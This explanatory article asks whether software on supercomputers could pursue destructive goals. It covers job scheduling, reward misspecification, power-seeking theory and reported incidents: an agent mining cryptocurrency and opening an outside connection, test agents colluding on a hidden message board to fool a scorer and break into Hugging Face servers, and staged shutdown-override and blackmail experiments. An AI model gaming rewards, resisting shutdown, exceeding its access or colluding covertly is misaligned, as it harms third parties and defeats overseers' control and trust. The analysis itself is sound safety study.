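# Could a supercomputer pursue destructive goals on its own, and what would stop it?

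## What is a supercomputer, and who decides what it does?

A supercomputer is a very large computer in which a fast network links thousands of processors so that they can work on one problem together. Scientists use supercomputers to simulate things they cannot test safely or at full size, such as the climate, an earthquake or a nuclear warhead. Technology companies build similar machines to create and run artificial intelligence (AI). People usually call these machines AI data centres, after the buildings that house them and their power, cooling and network equipment.

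The idea of a supercomputer with destructive goals conflates the machine with its software. The machine carries out whatever program it receives, and a program that forecasts rain uses the processors in much the same way as one that helps design a bomb. The practical questions are therefore who gets to run programs on the machine, and whether a program could start to act in ways that nobody asked for.

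### The parts

The best-known ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500, which comes out twice a year and ranks machines by their speed on one standard test, solving a huge set of linear equations. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). One exaflop/s is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. LineShine kept first place in November, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came second with 1.809 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). El Capitan is the better example because the laboratory publishes its user manuals.

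The machine has 11,520 nodes, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan*. Each node is a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory shared by four AMD chips, so the whole machine has 46,080 chips. Each chip combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor, the type of hardware that AI work relies on. A network called Slingshot carries data between the nodes so they can work as one machine.

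A supercomputer needs storage for its results. *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Guide* (Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues, 2026) lists a shared file system of 401 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and a smaller, faster store close to the nodes. It also lists 44 management nodes, from which staff run the system, and 32 login nodes. Most users connect directly only to the login nodes.

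### One job, from login to end

Suppose a physicist at Livermore wants to simulate how a warhead component ages. She connects to a login node over a classified network, using two-factor authentication. Login nodes are for editing files and launching jobs, and the laboratory forbids heavy calculation on them.

There she writes a short script that lists her program and the resources it needs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Slurm Overview*, a guide to a scheduler that many other centres use, lists what a user must specify: a queue, an account, a service level, a number of nodes and a time limit. On El Capitan the account is called a "bank", and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Running jobs flux and mpi* states that a user without one cannot run anything.

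She submits the script with a single command to El Capitan's scheduler, a program called Flux. Flux puts her work, now called a job, in a queue and calculates its priority from her bank's share of the machine and how much computing the bank has already used. In the main queue, a job can use up to 4,150 nodes, a little over a third of the machine, for up to 24 hours. To run a bigger batch job, she would have to ask the laboratory for dedicated time.

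When enough nodes come free, Flux reserves them and starts the program across all of them at once. The processes swap intermediate results over the network and write their output to storage. Flux records an exit code of 0 if the program finishes normally and a different code if it crashes. She can cancel the job with one command, and Flux ends it if it reaches its time limit. When the job ends, the nodes go back into the pool. SchedMD, which develops the scheduler Slurm, says Slurm's control software on each node "waits for work, executes that work, returns status, and waits for more work."

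The hardware doesn't choose anything in this sequence. The scheduler continually selects jobs, but only by using a formula and within limits that the staff set.

Software can already request computing power on a machine like this without a person present, under the name of whoever launched it. El Capitan has a small queue for jobs that automated software tests submit. Pankajakshan and colleagues also give a command that lets a running job queue another to start when it ends, which is convenient for long simulations. The 24-hour limit applies to each job separately, so a program that keeps queuing its own successor can continue well past it, as long as its bank stays valid and no one steps in.

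### A scientific machine beside an AI data centre

El Capitan belongs to the US government. The US Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* traces it to a programme that began after underground nuclear tests ended in 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, needed another way to judge whether ageing warheads still worked. Its laboratories at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia share the machine. Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online* also mentions other classified research. Open science runs on a smaller companion machine, Tuolumne, which Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) links to climate and earthquake modelling.

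SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI uses the site itself, and so do Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with SpaceXAI. This information comes from *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the site's size from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings.

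| | El Capitan | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 46,080 | about 440,000 |
| Speed | 1.809 exaflop/s on the TOP500 test (64-bit numbers) | about 2,200 exa-operations/s at peak (8-bit numbers) |
| Power | 29.7 MW on the TOP500 test | about 946 MW of capacity |
| Cost | $600 million | about $35.8 billion |
| Sources | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory; Tom's Hardware; Live Science | Epoch AI |

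Colossus 2 can draw roughly thirty times the power and cost about sixty times as much. Their speeds are harder to compare because scientific simulation needs precise numbers (64 bits each), while AI models can use rougher ones (8 bits or fewer), which a chip can process far faster. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a new US government machine, at 0.317 exaflop/s on 64-bit work and a peak of 20 on 8-bit AI training, a ratio of about 63 on the same hardware.

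Colossus 2's capacity of 946 MW exceeds the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second in November, behind an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle with about 1,037 MW. The site figures are estimates of how much power each site can draw, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026).

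Colossus 2 does not appear in the TOP500's top ten. Owners have to run the test and submit a result, and many never do, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The list is also a poor guide to where computing is growing. The combined speed of its 500 machines rose 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, and only 27 of them were new. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. For anyone worried about what the biggest machines might do, the main owners to watch are companies. Five of them own an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to TOP500 commentary reported in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

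The two kinds of machine are becoming less distinct. The government has reserved half of Lux's hours for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme whose aims include AI agents that automate research. El Capitan's owner plans AI assistants that learn from classified data.

### What changes when the program is an AI model

People in the field call computing power "compute". They measure total work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and speed in FLOP per second. At its TOP500 speed, El Capitan would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a day. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, but the developer also needs the data and algorithms.

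An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a long list of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. During training, software feeds the model vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it to another suitable machine. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A model is therefore much harder to confine to one place than the supercomputer that trained it, which weighs many tonnes and needs its own power supply.

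Running a trained model is called inference. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training the model did in total, so a large site can run many copies of the model at once.

After the first kind of training, developers often apply another, called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can sometimes earn a high score in ways the developer did not foresee.

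A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To make an AI agent, developers wrap the model in software that treats some of its outputs as commands, executes them, and feeds the results back in as the next input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents. An agent with access to a login node can issue the same command as the physicist, with the same effect.

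### Four sources of a harmful instruction

A supercomputer's owner decides what it is for. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists the modernisation of two nuclear warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, among the work that El Capitan supports. Some people would call that purpose destructive and others would call it deterrence. Either way, the machine is doing what its owner bought it to do, and login checks and job limits won't prevent that because the owner sets them.

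An authorised user may run a program other than the one they have permission to run. Users must specify in a job script who pays, how many nodes the job needs and how long it will run, but not what the program is for. AI data centres also have more layers of users. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Memphis, and Anthropic runs its software on some of them. If that software serves Claude to the public, people are sending work to Colossus 2 without ever having heard of it.

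An intruder has no permission to use the machine, so they use someone else's account. Slurm can issue a digital signature to prove that a job is authorised to run on particular nodes, but the signature will still be valid if an intruder submits the job from a stolen account. Security zones and access checks are meant to keep intruders out before they reach the scheduler.

The remaining source is an AI system on the machine. In this case, an authorized user launches an agent from a genuine account to do a legitimate task, and partway through the agent takes a step that no one requested.

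Misuse is harm that a person directs, whether that person is an owner, a user or an intruder, and even if they use an AI model to do it. Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways its operators can't constrain, with possibly catastrophic results. Ordinary software faults are neither. For example, a large program on El Capitan can overwhelm the shared file system by loading its libraries on thousands of nodes at once, a nuisance that engineers fix.

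Specialists disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a strict definition from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If an agent carried on after an order to stop, and staff closed its account an hour later, that hour would plausibly count as loss of control under the European wording, but not under the strict definition, because regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible.

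*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". It borrows three bands from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviation" covers harm that falls short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control is severe and hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be. A scale like this is more useful than a single threshold for judging what happens on real machines, because a small incident can count as evidence about larger ones without being called a catastrophe.

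People can also lose control of AI systems without the systems defying them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, and active loss of control, in which the systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. The paper concentrates on active cases that are "unintentional". A footnote explains that this means the humans did not intend to lose control, which leaves open whether the AI system intends anything.

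## Could software running on one have goals of its own?

The answer depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. A goal can be an objective that a programmer writes down, such as the formula that El Capitan's scheduler, Flux, uses to rank the jobs in its queue. It can also be a tendency that a model picks up in training to act in ways that lead to the same sort of outcome from different starting points. If someone blocks one route and the model takes another to the same result, it has a goal in this sense. A goal can also be a wish, like the physicist's hope that her simulation will finish before the weekend.

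A learned tendency is enough to make software dangerous. A good chess program beats nearly everyone, and it helps opponents to predict its moves as if it wanted to win. Whether it wants anything doesn't affect the result. Similarly, an agent with a learned tendency to keep its job running would cause staff the same trouble whether or not it had feelings about it.

A model's learned tendencies can also differ from the objective its developer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the reward formula is part of the training software and may not be contained in the finished weights. An engineer who reads the formula learns what the developer tried to encourage, but the model may behave differently.

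### Why more processors do not add a goal

El Capitan's hardware does not make choices when it runs a job, and doubling the number of chips would not change that. A weather model gives a more detailed forecast when it runs on the whole machine instead of a single node, but it does not develop a preference for any kind of weather, however large the machine.

Extra computing power matters indirectly, by allowing larger models and letting agents work for longer. Agents already choose some of their own intermediate steps. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a sceptical paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to download a software library to solve a coding problem. The researchers expect this ability to grow as models become larger and more capable. More compute can therefore help an agent act on its tendencies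 more effectively, but those tendencies depend on the training data and the rewards.

### How a reward goes wrong

Suppose a computing centre wants correct simulations, so it trains an agent to run them and gives the agent one point for every job that finishes normally, with exit code 0. A proper simulation takes an hour, so the agent earns one point an hour by running them. A script that does nothing also ends with exit code 0 but takes only a minute, so the agent can earn 60 points an hour by running that instead.

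At first the agent submits the empty script by accident, in 1% of its attempts. A very simple training rule would multiply each behaviour's share by its score, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. In the first round, the empty script gets 0.01 × 60 = 0.60 and the proper simulation gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the empty script's share rises to 0.60 ÷ 1.59, or about 38%. After a second round it is about 97%. Real training software is more complicated and takes smaller steps, but it also strengthens whatever scores well. The agent learns to fake its work without being told to and without needing any notion of cheating.

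If the centre required an output file, training would favour the quickest script that writes one. The centre could hire someone to check the results, which would help to the extent that the person can tell good results from bad ones. Training could also teach the agent to resist interruptions. If staff stop it halfway through each day for maintenance, it loses half its possible points. Any behaviour that delays the stop will earn more points, so training will strengthen that behaviour if the agent ever happens to try it.

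A correct reward can still produce the wrong tendency, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, if the nearest storage always belonged to the agent's own project during training, the agent could learn to use whatever storage is nearest, and keep doing so on a machine where that storage belongs to someone else.

This worry predates modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a bottle factory with a program that maximises production, whose owner goes bankrupt because no one will buy all the bottles. He also pointed to programs that learned checkers from their past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He took this as evidence that a machine can produce something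 nobody put into it.

Researchers now routinely study misspecified rewards, and even Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge a large literature on them. They also accept one result from a study in which AI models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, tried to in 8%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such faults would last long enough to cause a disaster. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still only technologies. They argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail at less important work long before anyone gave it power over serious decisions.

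That is a good reason to expect developers to catch crude failures. A physicist would soon notice the empty script, but it would pass any test that checked only exit codes, and test writers may overlook the same things as the people who wrote the reward. Models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models sorted transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real conversations with high sensitivity. They reasonably object to calling this awareness, but a model that merely responds to the difference could still behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

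### Why different goals could lead to the same steps

A misspecified reward explains why an agent might fake its results. It takes a further argument to explain why an agent might resist a shutdown or gather computing power, whatever its task happened to be. The argument has five steps:

1. People may give a machine a purpose that differs from what they want, and the machine may act too fast for them to correct it. If they can't intervene in time, Wiener warned, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".
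2. Making the machine more capable does not correct its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. As Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a machine could have a great deal of it and no interest in morality.
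3. Some steps help with almost any purpose. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes the point with a chess robot: it can't play chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Bostrom's list also includes keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent and improving technology.
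4. A capable enough machine will find these steps and take them, unless something prevents it. Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".
5. Some of these steps bring the machine into conflict with people. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot with the sole instruction to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

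The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Current models learn from human writing, which makes them very unusual among the minds that could exist. This is only partly reassuring, because human writing describes many people who lie and seize power, and Summerfield and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models can copy those strategies.

Bostrom also limits the claim that certain steps help with almost any goal. Staying in operation helps with a goal that extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Gathering resources may use up more than it yields, especially if competitors already hold them. Computing time tomorrow could be very useful to an agent with a month-long research task, but not to a model that answers one question and stops. So the argument applies better to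 long-running agents than to chatbots.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine has to struggle against. He notes that most people file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. An AI system might likewise avoid shutdown because being shut down would interfere with its other goals.

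To counteract these steps, Russell proposes changing the goal itself. He would build a robot to serve human values but leave it uncertain about what they are. If a person reaches for the off switch, the robot can treat this as evidence that it is about to do something wrong, which gives it a reason not to interfere. Russell wrote in 2016 that the methods for learning values from people's behaviour were at an early stage.

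Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on controls around the system than on alignment research, which tries to give models the right goals. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, quotes their description of alignment research as "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". They would treat AI safety like cybersecurity, as a continuing job of finding and fixing particular weaknesses. The quoted description fits misuse better than misspecified rewards, which can cause harm even when nobody uses the computer for anything bad. Their practical advice still applies to misspecified rewards, because a scheduler's time limit ends a job whatever goal the program has.

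AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that controlling AI without aligning it is not enough. The central disagreement is whether an AI system could find ways round its controls faster than engineers could repair them. That depends on how capable the system is, so controls that work today may fail against a later model.

The essay also calls catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative of the risks it discusses. That fairly describes the evidence about catastrophes, but the reply objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. Researchers already see misalignment in small cases, so it seems unwise to wait for a large one.

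### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical version of part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as any policy can.

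In a simple example, an agent makes one move, either to a state called Off or to one of two other states, A and B, and then stays there for ever. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four. If there were 1,000 other states and every reward was different, Off would be best in only one arrangement in 1,001. Survival has no value of its own in this example. Off is usually not the best state because it is only one of many.

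Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Their proof shuffles which states get which rewards. If the agent could settle in Off or in other states, then for any reward function, at least as many shuffles favour avoiding Off as favour ending there. With two or more alternatives to Off, a strict majority of shuffles favour avoiding it for some reward functions. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the game stays on a single final screen after a ghost catches the player, while a living player can reach thousands of lasting patterns of states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the usual score.

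The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the starting state, which the formula subtracts because the agent had no control over being there. E means the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to a neighbour has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

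These results concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained models may meet none of these conditions. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. The training reward shaped a language model's weights, but the model needn't be maximising that reward, or anything else, when people use it. Many of its tasks also end within minutes, so a result about average reward over unlimited time may not apply.

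In the theorem, "most" counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to pick a reward that produces good behaviour. Turner and colleagues replied that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They expected their main conclusions to extend to less ideal agents but had not proved it, and they had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others. The theorem does show that a machine could avoid shutdown without a human-like survival instinct, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular trained model will do so.

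### What staged experiments can show

Researchers have tested real models for this behaviour, mostly in invented situations that might bring it out. In one experiment, models solving maths problems were instructed to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. In another, a model playing a role at a fictional company learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and used this for blackmail.

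Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) to the attempts to teach apes human language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe excited researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has similar faults: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its results in language that implies beliefs and desires.

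Some apparent examples of AI models pursuing their own goals depended on how people set up the tests. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The blackmail scenario left the model no other way to meet its goal. In shutdown tests, a model told both to finish its task and to stop has contradictory instructions, so failing to stop is not necessarily a sign that it is dangerous.

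These criticisms seriously weaken any claim that models want to survive, and they make it hard to say how often models would act this way in ordinary use. The dessert comparison is less convincing as reassurance, because wavering about stopping is more serious than wavering about dessert. An agent that does so will sometimes fail to stop, and its operators need to know that whatever the explanation is.

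Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone and without behaving like one at home. This is a persuasive argument that a model can play a destructive role without wanting to do harm. But it overlooks that a model's performance, unlike an actor's, can do real damage, because an agent's software runs the commands the model writes. If an agent on a login node plays a saboteur and issues a command to delete files, the software deletes them.

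The paper calls for better evidence, such as data on how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions, but it doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models. Cases outside these scripted scenarios would also be useful evidence, such as the ROME and Hugging Face incidents covered in the next section.

### Destruction as an aim and as a side effect

Software can aim to cause destruction, most obviously when a person asks it to, which is misuse. A model might also take on a destructive role it learned from human writing, if something in its instructions prompted it to. But the argument about useful steps does not require the software to be hostile. Bostrom warns against expecting human passions in machines, and Russell dismisses the Hollywood idea of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" as silly.

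A machine could cause destruction as a side effect if its goal left out something people value. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as this produced more decimals. If it predicted that it could calculate more decimals without people, it would have a reason to destroy them, because they might interfere and because it could use the matter in their bodies.

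Bostrom's machine is vastly more capable than any human and can acquire resources easily. An agent on an existing supercomputer could do far less, and its side effects would be more mundane. It might delete another team's results to free up storage, or queue so many jobs that a flood forecast is delayed. Staff would have to compare what the agent was doing with the task it was given, because they would find no signs of malice.

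## Have AI systems already used computing power in ways nobody asked for?

Yes, this has happened at least three times, all during training or testing. A coding agent called ROME diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency while a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Later that month, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into public software.

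Any of these agents might have had an aim of its own, meaning a learned tendency, or might have carried an assigned task too far. The two explanations overlap, because an agent that will do almost anything to pass a test also has a learned tendency. It helps to ask whether the agent kept working towards the result its operators wanted, a good score by any means, or something unrelated to the task, such as money.

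### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how developers built ROME, an AI agent that writes and tests software. During reinforcement learning, each of ROME's attempts at a task ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and restricts each one's network access.

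Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do huge amounts of arithmetic to earn digital money. The developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

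The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which ROME was using tools and running code, and their logs showed that ROME had issued the commands that caused it. ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, of a kind that can give someone remote access, and had used the team's graphics processors for mining. Its tasks did not include or require either step.

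That is a sensible way to trace the problem, but readers have to take the result on trust. The developers mention a statistical analysis of their logs, but their account of the incident gives only categories of unsafe behaviour, with no counts. They don't say how many processors ROME diverted, for how long, at what cost, or in what share of its attempts. They also don't say who would have received the money.

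They report no outside check either. When Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* covered the story, neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in an international database, was written by AI software from press coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its explanation of why the case counts as an incident is mostly about other stories, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

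The developers call the mining and the connection "instrumental side effects" of training, a phrase that recalls the argument that money and computing power help with almost any goal. That argument doesn't seem to fit ROME, which earned its points on set tasks, since cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests. The developers don't report that ROME tried to spend any money or use the outside connection to finish a task.

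The mining could have a more ordinary explanation than a pursuit of money. Intruders often install mining software on servers they have hijacked, so a model trained on a lot of text about computer security could reproduce the pattern while trying out commands. ROME might also have run someone else's code with a miner hidden inside, since the team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public collections of code. The developers don't discuss either possibility. Their account is reasonable evidence that an agent can divert computing power without being asked, but weak evidence that ROME was after money.

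### The attack on Hugging Face

There is much more evidence about the OpenAI agents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The people who built ExploitGym estimate that in 30–40% of cases the specified flaw doesn't offer a way in.

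From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across traces of one another in an internal service that supplied software, and began leaving messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research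 model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents organised themselves. One with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. The agents also had conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait, and vetoing a plan.

OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private collections of code. They also took over a machine that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. The agents therefore used OpenAI's computing power for something OpenAI didn't want, and used the machines of two other owners without permission. Hugging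 Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

#### What were the agents after?

The early explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack this way, as did Fortune (2026) in late July. After the investigators published their findings, Platformer's columnist acknowledged that he had been getting this wrong.

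Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check the record of each attempt and reject any flag that came from a forbidden route. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents searched Hugging Face for records of other attempts that might show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

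The investigators used an AI model to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's own text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
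| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason in about 60% of cases, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason in about 30%. The investigators didn't check this sorting in detail and warn that the two reasons are often hard to tell apart. The theft explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get a passing score, even by cheating.

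#### How good is the evidence?

The findings about motive depend on the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. These notes are useful but may not fully or accurately explain the behaviour. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case its summary played down a plainly deceptive act. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

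OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to concentrate on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, although the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

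Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the staged experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. Nobody had written a scenario that pointed the agents towards Hugging Face, and the investigators could count how many took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. But there was no comparison group, so no one knows how many would have joined in if their tasks had been solvable, or if hundreds of others hadn't already been taking part.

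#### A passing score, and a habit of helping

The agents clearly had a goal in the sense of a learned tendency to seek a passing score. When one route failed, they tried another. On 6 July, before the main tests began, OpenAI wiped an earlier message board its agents had been using, and by 8 July agents had built a new one by a different method.

Agents also did this outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in training couldn't open the linked files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through to the internet to fetch them. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. OpenAI reports that the internal research model was in training while agents had this unintended message board and internet access. If attempts that used them scored better, training would have strengthened the habit, just as it would strengthen the use of an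 empty script that earns points. This explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators did not test it.

Carrying an assigned task too far explains most of what the agents did, but not why some of them sacrificed their own chances of success to help others. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible to finish, because the results would be useful to the group. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training agents to cooperate in some situations might have caused this. If so, the agents had learned to help whoever was working alongside them, and did so in a test where OpenAI wanted them to work alone.

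These sacrifices also count against the idea that the agents were trying to survive. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, and by Bostrom's reasoning, each copy would have little reason to protect itself.

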